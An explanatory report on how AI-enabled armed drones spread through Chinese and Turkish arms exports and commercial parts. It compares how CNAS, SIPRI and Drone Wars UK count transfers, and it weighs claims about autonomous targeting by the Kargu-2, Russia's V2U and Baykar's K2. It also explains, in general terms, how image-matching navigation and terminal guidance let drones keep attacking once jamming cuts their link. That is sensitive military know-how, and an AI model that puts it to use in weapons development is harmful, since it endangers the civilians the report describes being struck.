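# The spread of AI-enabled drones through Chinese and Turkish arms exports and the commercial drone market

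## What is being sold, and how the sales are counted

An armed drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that carries weapons or is itself the weapon. For many years only a few states had any, including the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom. *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list that the London-based monitoring group Drone Wars UK updated in November 2026, has 54 entries and covers only larger, reusable drones. Much of the spread has come through exports by Chinese state and private firms and by Turkish firms led by the family-owned company Baykar, and through the ordinary commercial trade in camera drones and electronic parts.

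Some of the drones sold through these routes are AI-enabled, meaning that machine-learning software helps them navigate or helps detect, track or choose targets. Nobody knows how many, because arms-trade trackers count deals, deliveries or states, and these counts don't show whether a drone has such software.

### The drones

A medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drone is about the size of a light aircraft. A crew on the ground flies it over a radio or satellite link, watches an area for many hours, releases guided bombs or missiles, and brings the aircraft home. China exports the Wing Loong II, made by Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group, part of the state aviation conglomerate AVIC, and the CH-4, made by the state space contractor CASC. Turkey's best-known model is Baykar's Bayraktar TB2, and Turkish Aerospace Industries sells a rival, the Anka. *The Sky's the Limit* (2025), a study of Chinese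 exports by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, reports that the Chinese models are cheap and can stay up for a long time, though they may be slower than American ones or carry less.

A loitering munition flies to an area, circles while its operator or its software looks for a target, and destroys itself in the attack. Turkey's Kargu-2, a small rotor-driven model, was reportedly used in Libya as early as 2020. China's CASC makes another, the CH-901. One-way attack drones such as Iran's Shahed-136 are similar but usually fly to a point their crew has set before launch. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes in *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* that better guidance and engines are making them more like short-range missiles. People who compile arms statistics have to decide whether to count them as drones or missiles.

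FPV (first-person-view) drones are much smaller. The pilot steers through the drone's camera, and the drone often carries an explosive charge into its target. Parts matter more than finished models because workshops near the front assemble FPV drones from motors, batteries and circuit boards that anyone can order. Commercial camera drones, such as the Mavic series from the Chinese firm DJI, are consumer products that soldiers use to spot targets or drop grenades. Turkey has no comparable maker in that market.

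### Licences and promises

A firm that wants to sell an armed drone abroad needs an export licence, which is its own government's permission to ship a specific item to a specific buyer. The government can refuse or attach conditions. It usually asks first for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the weapon and promises not to pass it on without the seller's consent. If the buyer gives the drone to a neighbouring country or a militia anyway (a re-export), the seller's government can withhold spare parts or future sales, but only if it discovers the transfer and considers it serious enough to act.

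Dual-use goods are products with both civilian and military uses, such as camera drones, electric motors, image sensors, and the small computers that run AI software. Governments control exports of only some of them, usually those above a technical threshold, and the rest are traded like any other merchandise. Turkey's government approves exports of the TB2, while a camera drone flying over a trench may have been made as a consumer good and resold several times. Governments also try to restrain exports of missiles and large drones through the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary agreement.

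### How the market opened

Israel has built drones since the 1970s and was among the first countries to develop both MALE drones and loitering munitions, according to *UAVs* (2026), a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. Israel and the United States had the export market largely to themselves until the 2010s. Washington withheld armed drones even from close partners, and China filled the gap, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, complained in 2017. By then China had supplied CH-4s to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and armed drones to seven more states, including Egypt, Nigeria and Pakistan. Chinese drones were also cheaper, as Fortune (2016) noted when it attributed the growth in the number of states with armed drones largely to Chinese technology. Turkey followed around 2020. In CNAS's *Drone Proliferation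 Dataset* (2024), Chinese sales peak in 2014 and Turkey is the largest supplier by 2021. CNAS attributes Turkey's rise to favorable coverage of its drones in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and to quick delivery. All six countries that acquired their first military drones in 2022 got the Turkish TB2.

### Sixty-nine armed-drone sales

That dataset is the source of the most quoted number in the subject. Molly Campbell, a researcher at CNAS, looked for every transfer of a military-grade aerial drone of any size between 1995 and 1 September 2023. Campbell counted completed and ongoing sales, leases, gifts and "secondary proliferation", in which someone passes on a drone after its first delivery. Of the 633 transfers found, roughly 40 per cent went to the European theatre, 134 to the Middle East and 84 to Africa. Africa's total includes 51 transfers since January 2020, more in under four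 years than in the previous 25.

The well-known figure comes from a much smaller subset, the 69 sales of armed drones that China, Turkey and the United States have together made to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65 per cent of these sales (about 45), China 26 per cent (about 18) and the United States 8 per cent (about 6).

The percentages for that subset count each sale once, whatever its size, so Albania's contract for three TB2s counts as much as Poland's for 24. They also cover only three sellers, leaving out Israel, whose Heron TP Germany ordered in 2022, and Iran, whose Mohajer-6 has turned up in Ethiopia and Sudan. Adding them would lower Turkey's share, but CNAS does not report by how much. The Filing Drawer's *droning on*, a newsletter article that charts all 633 transfers, armed and unarmed, puts the United States and Israel far ahead of everyone else, with Turkey as a recent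 arrival. CNAS's data support the narrower claim that Turkey has signed the most armed-drone deals of the three sellers since 2018.

Others have applied the 65 per cent figure more broadly. Baykar (2025) cited CNAS for the claim that Turkey "controls 65% of the global UAV export market", which Campbell had not measured. In *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025), Pinar Tank gives Turkish drones 65 per cent of the "global military drone market". In June 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report that Turkey supplied about 65 per cent of the armed drones used worldwide, with no source for the figure. That last claim cannot be literally true, because Ukrainian companies alone were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and Ukraine's forces were using more than 200,000 a month.

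### Why Turkey leads in armed drones and ranks eleventh in arms

SIPRI maintains the standard public database of arms transfers. SIPRI measures deliveries, whereas CNAS counts deals. Its unit, the trend-indicator value, represents the military resources transferred rather than the price the buyer paid. In an example from SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, one new F-15 fighter is worth 75 million units, so the six that the United States delivered to Qatar in 2025 came to 450 million. A second-hand weapon counts for 40 per cent as much as a new one. When SIPRI does not know a weapon's production cost, it compares the weapon with others by weight, speed, range, payload, electronics and year of production.

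On that scale, *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) ranks China fifth in the world for 2021–25, with 5.6 per cent of all exports of major arms, and Turkey eleventh, with 1.8 per cent. Turkey's export volume rose 122 per cent from the previous five years, while China's rose 11 per cent. China's share of all major arms exports was about three times Turkey's, but Turkey outsold China by five to two in CNAS's data on armed-drone sales.

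Both can be true because drones count for little on SIPRI's scale. A TB2 is a propeller aircraft of some 700 kg, and it scores a small fraction of what a fighter does on any comparison of weight, speed and payload. Combat aircraft and major warships carry the most military value, and at the end of 2025 China had orders or advanced negotiations for 90 combat aircraft and 11 major warships. Turkey's exports consist mostly of armoured vehicles, ships, drones and missiles, according to *Turkey’s arms industry* by the British group Campaign Against Arms Trade. Indonesia has said it will buy 48 Turkish fighters, but Turkey is still developing the aircraft. Pakistan took 61 per cent of China's total, and the other 46 buyers shared the rest.

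Turkish defence exports reached $10 billion in 2025, according to Reuters. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's Baykar maintains leadership in global UCAV exports* (2026) reports the company's own figure of $2.2 billion for the same year. If the two figures are comparable, Baykar, which makes most of Turkey's armed-drone sales, accounted for a little over a fifth of the country's defence export revenue.

### Counting the states that have them

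A third approach is to count the states that operate armed drones rather than the deals. Fortune counted at least ten in February 2016. IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021) counted at least 20 in December 2021, and Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counted 48 in March 2025. The same group's list now has 54. The three publishers used different definitions, which partly explains the jump from 20 to 48, but the rise from 48 to 54 over 20 months comes from a single list with a consistent definition. Drone Wars UK counts 24 countries that have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021, and eight more that already had armed drones and have also imported Turkish ones. Ukraine, Qatar and Azerbaijan received TB2s before 2021.

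Some places on the list may not have a working fleet of their own. Jordan bought six Chinese CH-4Bs in 2016, was unhappy with them and put them up for sale; it has reportedly withdrawn them from service. In eastern Libya, contractors probably fly the Chinese and Turkish drones that reporters have traced to an airbase there. Somalia is listed even though Turkey told UN investigators in 2023 that the drones in Mogadishu belonged to Turkish forces.

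### What falls outside the counts

The three counts draw their boundaries in different places:

| | CNAS | SIPRI | Drone Wars UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a transfer | a delivery, weighted by military value | a state |
| Latest data | September 2023 | end of 2025 | November 2026 |
| Reusable drones under 150 kg | yes, if military-grade | no | no |
| Loitering munitions | yes | yes, as missiles | no |
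| Parts | no | engines and some sensors | no |
| AI functions | no | no | no |

SIPRI's totals include loitering munitions, but a reader who filters for drones will not find them. The totals exclude camera drones, which are too light and civilian in purpose. They also miss most FPV drones, because Ukraine builds its millions domestically using imported parts. IISS judges that neither Ukraine nor Russia could sustain its output without cheap off-the-shelf motors, batteries and microelectronics. The statistics on armed-drone transfers therefore capture little of the war that uses the most armed drones. They also miss foreign components in large drones. According to CAAT, British technology went into the TB2's bomb racks, but SIPRI's rules do not count this as a British transfer.

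Secrecy also hides some sales from these counts, which all rely mainly on open sources such as trade magazines, company statements, parades and satellite photographs. SIPRI's list of 28 countries that had ordered or received the TB2 up to 2024 omits Rwanda, but Drone Wars UK includes it because an analyst published a satellite image of a TB2 at a Rwandan airport. Satellite images from 2026 show Baykar's larger Akıncı at a remote base in southern Egypt, but it is unclear whether Egypt operates the drones or is keeping them safe for Sudan. SIPRI also leaves out illegal deliveries, which the supplying or receiving government has not authorised. Some re-exports fall into this category.

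Manufacturers' totals, by contrast, are too high. In February 2025 Baykar announced that the TB2 had entered the inventory of 34 nations, and counted Croatia among the NATO members that had it. Croatia had signed its contract in November 2024 but did not receive its first aircraft until November 2025. Baykar has since claimed contracts with 36 countries for the TB2 and 16 for the Akıncı, but these figures may include countries that have not yet received any aircraft.

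None of the three records whether an exported drone has AI functions, and better funding would not easily fix this. For each deal, SIPRI's registers list the weapon's designation and description, the numbers ordered and delivered, the years, and any comments. The designation identifies the airframe, but the same airframe can be sold with different software to different customers, and its software can change later with no new transfer to record. In August 2023, for example, a software upgrade let France base its American-made Reapers at home and fly them over its own territory, where they could not fly before. SIPRI excludes technology transfers and support services, and such an upgrade would most naturally be classed as one of these.

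An outsider who sees a drone on a runway or in a parade can't tell whether a pilot steers it all the way to impact or software takes over for the last stretch. The evidence has to come from makers' claims, pilots' accounts or wreckage, and it is often thin. IISS reports claims that the Ukrainian GOGOL-M, a carrier aircraft for FPV drones, can identify and attack targets autonomously, but adds that confirmed technical details are limited. The evidence is better for an upgraded Shahed-136 with a camera and AI, because Ukraine's military intelligence published a list of its components.

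## What the AI in these drones does

Much of the AI in these drones does what a pilot or a satellite signal used to do. Most of what outsiders know about its performance comes from the war in Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's radio and satellite links. A pilot who loses the link can no longer see through the camera or steer, but onboard software lets the drone continue its mission.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS wrote in early 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. Ukrainian firms sell many of these functions as separate modules, often smaller than a bar of soap, that fit many kinds of drone. A buyer can therefore get one function without the others, so a drone that navigates by itself may still need a person to find every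 target.

### Finding the way

Before launch, the crew loads satellite images of the route into the drone's memory. In flight, a camera photographs the ground, and software finds the closest match among the stored images to estimate the drone's position. The autopilot uses this estimate in place of satellite navigation. CSIS reports that some of Ukraine's long-range strike drones navigate this way, along routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints and cross a 60 km-wide strip of Russian jammers.

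A low-flying drone can also measure its height with a laser and compare the rise and fall of the ground with a stored map, as analysts at the London defence institute RUSI explain in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. The American manufacturer Skydio uses software that compares camera images to work out how far the drone has moved. At first this worked only below 30 metres, because the ground shows too few distinct features from higher up, but Skydio has since raised the limit to 300 metres.

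Image matching becomes unreliable where fighting has torn up the landscape, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. Fog, snow and darkness hamper optical sensors in general. People choose the target and the route. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, described receiving a 15-to-20-page plan that covers the mission minute by minute. When CSIS was writing, operators still flew most of the final approach by hand.

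### Recognising an object and following it

Detection software locates objects in video and labels each one. The labels in ZIR, a Ukrainian module trained on publicly available images, include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. CSIS puts the average range of such systems at 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres, and 2 km in ideal conditions. But a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that after almost two years of tests, the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The cameras may explain the difference as much as the software does, since many FPV drones still use low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap.

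Both armies put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns, and hide real ones under nets. Developers retrain their models on fresh footage to keep up. CSIS credits the software with spotting decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the software's most pressing problems. It gives no error rates that would show how well the software handles them. Objects that look alike are harder still. A tank resembles little else on a battlefield, as Calibre Defence points out, but soldiers on both sides travel in ordinary cars and vans, so correctly identifying a van doesn't show whether it is a military target. In most systems, the software highlights possible targets and the operator picks one.

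Tracking starts when the operator marks an object on the screen. The software then finds the same patch of the image in each new frame, without needing to identify the object. According to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the homing system on Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving shape that contrasts with its background and does not classify it. Tracking this way needs little computing power, but the software can slip from the target to something else nearby. In footage from January 2024 that the Institute for the Study of War describes, a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

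### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance turns the tracked position into steering commands for the last stretch of the flight. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed and switches on the lock. The drone then flies itself into the selected point, and the pilot can make small corrections while the link holds.

Russian units protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that cover a radius of some 200 to 300 metres. If the pilot locks on to the vehicle from outside that radius, the drone can fly the rest of the way without a link. Guidance also helps against moving vehicles, which are hard to hit by hand when the video arrives two or three seconds late. Both armies turned to fibre-optic cable as an alternative in 2024 and 2025, while machine vision was still unreliable. A drone on a cable is immune to jamming, but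 the cable's weight reduces its range and payload.

Terminal guidance does not help during the first part of the flight. The manufacturer who complained about camera range also said that crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to use the guidance. A guided drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin. People on foot are harder to track than vehicles. A person still finds the target and decides to attack it, but if the link fails after the drone locks on, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian comes into view.

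### What a hit costs

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an unguided FPV drone costs $400 and hits its target 20 per cent of the time. The cost per hit is the price divided by the hit rate:

$400 ÷ 0.20 = $2,000

Now add a guidance module that raises the price to $448 and the hit rate to 60 per cent:

$448 ÷ 0.60 ≈ $750

The crew also launches fewer than two drones per hit instead of five. At these prices, the module saves money once it raises the hit rate above 22.4 per cent, so even mediocre guidance is worth buying.

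The Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy charged $448 in September 2025 for its Vyriy-10 drone with TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. The module alone costs between $50 and $100.

The hit rates are much less certain. CSIS's interviewees agreed that autonomous navigation raises success from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The study describes this as three to four times more hits, but that multiple fits only a manual rate near 20 per cent. The study also gives a rate of 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots without any guidance, so their gain would be 1.4 to 2.7 times. These figures are estimates from soldiers and companies and are not based on a count of launches.

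Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* relays a report in Le Monde that all ten of the first trial launches of TFL-1 hit. The Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules, and one of its pilots said that about half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. Both samples are small, so ten hits out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 30 to 70 per cent, and ten out of ten with a true rate as low as around 70 per cent. A drop from trial to combat is expected, because trial crews can choose their conditions.

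At the Nemesis brigade's hit rate, a $448 drone costs about $900 per hit. A very good pilot who hits half the time with a $400 unguided drone does slightly better, at $800. On these numbers, the module mainly helps ordinary crews match the best ones. Training on the autonomous functions takes between half an hour and a day.

The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times as effective for 10 per cent more money. DroneXL, a drone news site, calculates that this would cut the cost of a successful strike by 40 to 70 per cent, but notes that its inputs are the manufacturer's claims, not independent test data. None of these accounts describes a trial in which the same crews flew with and without guidance under the same jamming.

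### Both armies in 2026

Ukraine now uses AI drones at scale, though in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither it nor Russia was doing so. Around 20 Ukrainian brigades had The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module by November 2025, and by July 2026 Ukrainian factories were fitting the company's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month, DroneXL reports. Units can order a guided FPV drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance, through state procurement or buy it with points earned for confirmed strikes. Its operator designates a target from up to 1 km away.

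Tens of thousands of guidance modules a month are enough for only a minority of the FPV drones that Ukraine uses, although other firms make modules too. Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most drones at the front would have similar systems within six to nine months.

The bigger change in 2026 was in attacks farther behind the front. Since the spring, Ukraine has used AI guidance on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones to attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the fighting, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). Ukraine's defence ministry hopes to buy 100,000 such drones for 2027.

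Russia has done the same with cheaper hardware. Bondar writes that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has basic homing. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with some 400 Lancets. The first Molniyas cost around $300 each, while estimates for a Lancet reach about $50,000. Russia also added a kit called Seeker to its Gerans (its version of the Shahed-136) and, in July 2026, to the Gerbera, a $10,000 drone that began as a decoy. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines*, a Geran's operator selects a truck or locomotive from about a kilometre away, and the software stays locked on despite jamming.

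A person still chooses the target in most attacks with AI guidance. The French research institute Ifri reaches the same conclusion about the war as a whole. Those choices can still be unlawful. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russian drone units have orders to hit fuel stations, buses and passenger cars near the front, and that Gerberas with the Seeker kit are among the weapons meant for these attacks.

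### Flying in groups

Drones flying as a group must each track their neighbours' positions, either by radio or by recognising them through a camera. The software then adjusts each drone's steering to keep the formation. In more ambitious designs, it also divides targets among the drones and reassigns them when a drone is lost. Radio messages can be jammed, and cameras work only while the drones are in view of one another. A human operator typically sets the mission and supervises the group.

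Manufacturers have for years promised drone swarms that coordinate their own actions. In 2021 the Russian firm Kronshtadt presented a combat drone that would command up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight, and in 2023 it announced a partnership to develop swarm-control software. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm one either. CSIS found only small Ukrainian experiments in early 2025. Keeping formation is much easier to demonstrate than making shared decisions about targets, so a video of drones flying in formation doesn't show that they can choose targets together.

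### When the drone chooses

Autonomous target selection requires little new technology. The detection software passes its list of objects directly to terminal guidance without a person approving the choice, so every weakness in detection carries over into the attack. The crew decides when and where to launch and what kinds of object the software should look for, but not which particular vehicle or person the drone hits.

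Weapons have selected their own targets for decades. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, circles for hours and dives on air-defence radars when it detects their emissions. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone analyst affiliated with George Mason University, explains that image-recognition software might mistake a child in the street for a soldier, whereas a radar-seeking weapon would not target the child, who carries no powerful radar. His explanation appears in an article by James Vincent of The Verge, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* for the Red Cross's online casebook.

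Firms openly advertise autonomous strikes. China's Ziyan has promoted its Blowfish helicopter drone for them, and The Fourth Law plans to move from terminal guidance to autonomous search and destroy. But outsiders can rarely confirm that a drone was used autonomously. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn said.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous case is from Libya. In March 2020, forces loyal to the UN-backed government began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's troops, with Turkish help. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2. The Panel wrote that crews had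 programmed these weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. It also listed the transfer of the Kargu-2 as a Turkish violation of the embargo.

The Panel's passage describes how the weapons were programmed, and it names no particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose a target with its link off. Newspapers took it as a report of the first time a robot had hunted people by itself, but the Panel did not write that. "Remotely engaged" could equally describe an attack by an operator at the controls. Vincent's article attributes "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces, but in the Panel's text the phrase directly follows a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally refers to them.

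The specialists Vincent interviewed disagreed about how much to infer. Kallenborn thought the Panel had heavily implied autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate that way but said nobody necessarily knew whether it had. He noted that rockets and howitzers were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to say what killed whom. STM described machine-learning software that responds to targets including vehicles and people, but this shows only what the company was selling. In a separate George Mason University interview, *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn was more cautious, saying, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people".

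*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), takes the plausible middle position that the drones could probably pick out moving objects and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities or judge whether an attack was legal. The Libyan case is good evidence that Turkey had exported a weapon with an autonomous mode by 2020, but weak evidence that anyone used that mode on people.

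### Russia's V2U

The evidence for the V2U is much better, because Ukraine has the wreckage. The V2U is a small propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kg, and it first appeared in combat in February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published its findings on 9 June 2025, and *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) summarises them. The directorate says the drone's key feature is its ability to search for and select targets autonomously.

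Most of the V2U's parts are Chinese, including the engine, GPS module, servos, solid-state drive and laser rangefinder. Its computer combines a board from the Chinese firm Leetop with a Jetson Orin, an AI processor module from the American company Nvidia. The image sensor comes from Sony. The drone probably navigates by matching camera images to stored pictures, since it has a single GPS module, a good camera and a large drive.

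That drone also had a modem and a Ukrainian SIM card that let an operator fly it manually. Bondar reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no external communication system. She concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

Without a modem, nobody could approve a target after launch, but the software did not necessarily choose one, since a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link, as the original Shahed-136 does. The evidence that the software selects targets is the Nvidia computer, the recognition software that the drones reportedly run, and their behaviour. Bondar writes that they use YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection network, but also that they recognise things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category. These descriptions seem inconsistent, because a YOLO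 network normally gives every object a category. Analysts outside Russia do not know what the developers trained the network to attack.

The best-known incident took place in May 2025 at Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, reported that seven of them formed a circle overhead and then dived at a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a market. Bondar interprets this as the group choosing its own targets. But V2Us still carried modems at the time, so an operator could have been involved. The evidence of missing modems comes from a later version of the drone.

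According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, if the drones did choose their own targets, either the software could not tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers use them.

The V2U drones have different colours on their wings, which suggests that they recognise one another by camera, though Bondar calls this an inference. Almost all of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with the country that makes the drone, but photographs of the parts are public. The V2U is the strongest documented candidate for a drone that selects its targets by image recognition in combat. By mid-May 2025 Beskrestnov was counting 30 to 50 of them a day, so these were more than isolated trials.

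### Baykar's swarm at Keşan

Turkey's Baykar has advertised the same combination of functions for two new one-way attack drones. The K2 weighs 800 kg at take-off, carries a 200 kg warhead and has a range of more than 2,000 km. The Sivrisinek ("mosquito") is smaller, with a range above 1,000 km. On 17 April 2026 the company flew them together at its test centre in Keşan, in north-western Turkey.

Baykar (2026) announced that the flight had demonstrated swarm autonomy, navigation without satellites, automatic target detection and automatic strikes, but the events it describes are more modest. Five K2s took off within five minutes and flew in several formations, and ten Sivrisineks joined below them. The Sivrisineks then dived on "designated coordinates". One K2 left the group and made a high-speed pass over coordinates also designated in advance.

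Someone had therefore chosen the points before the dives. The company never describes a drone finding, recognising and attacking an object. The claim about navigation may well be true, but the release does not mention any jamming during the flight or any measurement of how far the drones strayed.

Baykar repeated the formation flight with ten K2s on 1 August. Quwa's *Baykar Doubles K2 Kamikaze Drone Swarm to Ten Aircraft* (2026) concludes that the sortie demonstrated station-keeping and relative navigation in a larger group. According to Quwa, outside coverage of the April event describes operators supervising the mission while onboard software handles the spacing. By August, neither Baykar nor the Turkish government had announced an order for the K2 from Turkey's forces or from abroad.

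*Baykar displays previously little-known one-way attack UAV* (Binnie, 2026) identifies the Sivrisinek as a drone that analysts already knew as the YIHA III, developed jointly with Pakistan. Albania showed one at an air force ceremony in April 2025, so the airframe had reached other countries at least a year before Baykar advertised the swarm.

Sorted by type of evidence, the main cases look like this:

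| Drone or module | Advertised or claimed | Demonstrated | Observed in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 (Ukraine) | Two to four times the strike effectiveness for 10% more cost | Ten hits in ten trial launches | About half of one brigade's first 20 strikes; large-scale use by 2026 |
| Lancet (Russia) | Precise strikes on weak points, including on fast-moving targets | No independent test cited | Hits on artillery; one lock that slipped to debris; an operator's account of switching on AI for the final approach |
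| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | Autonomous attacks on vehicles and people | Swarm tests in Turkey | Presence in Libya; autonomous use unproven |
| V2U (Russia) | Target selection by AI, according to Ukrainian intelligence; maker unknown | Static display in Kazan, September 2024 | Flights without any modem; group attacks; target selection likely but unconfirmed |
| K2 and Sivrisinek (Turkey) | Swarming, navigation without satellites, automatic detection and strike | Formation flight; dives on coordinates chosen in advance | No confirmed use of these AI functions |

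## Armed drones from China's state and private firms

Most armed drones that China has exported are large aircraft that ground crews fly remotely, and state-owned groups make nearly all of them. The accusation that China exports autonomous weapons rests mainly on a much smaller helicopter drone from the private firm Ziyan.

### From maker to buyer

*Wings Along the BRI* (Alden, Fiala and colleagues, 2020) sorts Chinese drone exports up to that year by maker. CASC had sold the CH-3 and CH-4, and AVIC the Wing Loong I and II. A third state group, the missile maker CASIC, had sold two WJ-600s to Turkmenistan. Norinco, another large state arms maker, does not appear in the table.

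The groups sell through trading companies. CASC exports defence equipment through its subsidiary Aerospace Long-March International Trade (ALIT), and CATIC markets AVIC's aircraft. In May 2025, CATIC displayed a full-size model of AVIC's new AR-36 drone at an arms show in Malaysia, according to the defence publisher Janes (2025).

Every sale needs official approval, and the Ministry of Commerce regulates exports of military technology. The government may also help win the contract, as it seems to have done in Saudi Arabia. At an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2017, ALIT and TAQNIA, a Saudi state investment company, reportedly agreed to make CH-4s in Saudi Arabia. The agreement became part of a package that the two governments signed in Beijing when King Salman met Xi Jinping. The two countries also agreed to develop oil refineries and cooperate on China's Chang'e-4 Moon mission.

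Buyers usually get more than the aircraft. Wong reported for Janes in *Winning streak* that by 2020 the main Chinese suppliers were offering complete reconnaissance-and-strike packages. Sellers can also help during a war. The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) describes a video that Iraq's defence ministry released in 2015, the year its first CH-4s arrived. In it, a foreign adviser looks over the shoulders of senior Iraqi officers. Iraq was then fighting alongside the United States, but the adviser is not American, which suggests that China had sent people with its drones.

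Outsiders know little about prices, because sellers often include the drones in larger arms deals. The Takshashila Institution estimates that a CH-4 or a Wing Loong II costs $1–2 million, against $16 million for an American Reaper. Alden and colleagues put the CH-4 at 75 per cent of the Reaper's price in one passage and 75 per cent below it in another. Buyers also pay for more than the aircraft. The conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group puts a Turkish TB2 at around $5 million, but Croatia's contract for six, with weapons, maintenance and training, cost about $95 million, or nearly $16 million per aircraft. Chinese packages presumably cost several times the price of the airframe too. China reportedly lets buyers pay in instalments, or in commodities such as minerals.

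Some buyers want to build the drones themselves. Alden and colleagues wrote in 2020 that CASC was making CH-4s at the Saudi factory, but gave no output figure. In 2022 the state electronics group CETC formed a joint venture with a local firm to make drone components in Saudi Arabia. Pakistan's air force announced on social media in 2018 that a Pakistani state manufacturer and AVIC would jointly produce 48 Wing Loong IIs, but neither side has publicly acknowledged the deal since. Analysts suspect that Pakistan's armed drone, the Burraq, is a CH-3 built under licence. These agreements show that China is willing to share production, but they are poor evidence of how many drones the buyers have built.

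### Who bought what

China delivered 163 strike-capable drones between 2008 and 2018, according to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which uses SIPRI's figures. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan took about 70 per cent of all Chinese drones sold in that period, armed and unarmed.

The Takshashila Institution's later tally, also drawn from SIPRI, covers orders up to 2024. The table combines this tally with models and dates from Alden and colleagues and from Drone Wars UK.

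| Buyer | Chinese drones ordered (approx.) | Models and dates | Turkish armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 103 | CH-4, received 2021 | TB2, Akıncı |
| Saudi Arabia | 85 | CH-4 and Wing Loong I, ordered 2014; Wing Loong II, ordered 2017 | Akıncı, ordered 2023 |
| UAE | 50 | Wing Loong I, ordered 2011; Wing Loong II, ordered 2017 | TB2, Akıncı |
| Egypt | 42 | Wing Loong I, ordered 2016; Wing Loong II, ordered 2018 | none confirmed |
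| Algeria | 29 | CH-3 and CH-4, ordered 2017; Wing Loong II, seen 2023 | Aksungur, reportedly ordered 2022 |
| Iraq | 20 | CH-4, received 2015; CH-5, seen 2026 | none known |
| Nigeria | 9 | CH-3, ordered 2014; two Wing Loong IIs, received 2020 | TB2 |
| DR Congo | 9 | CH-4, from 2023 | none known |
| Serbia | 7 | CH-92, received 2020 | none; cancelled a planned purchase |
| Indonesia | 6 | CH-4, operational 2021 | Anka; TB3 and Akıncı on order |
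| Jordan | 6 | CH-4B, received 2016 | none known |

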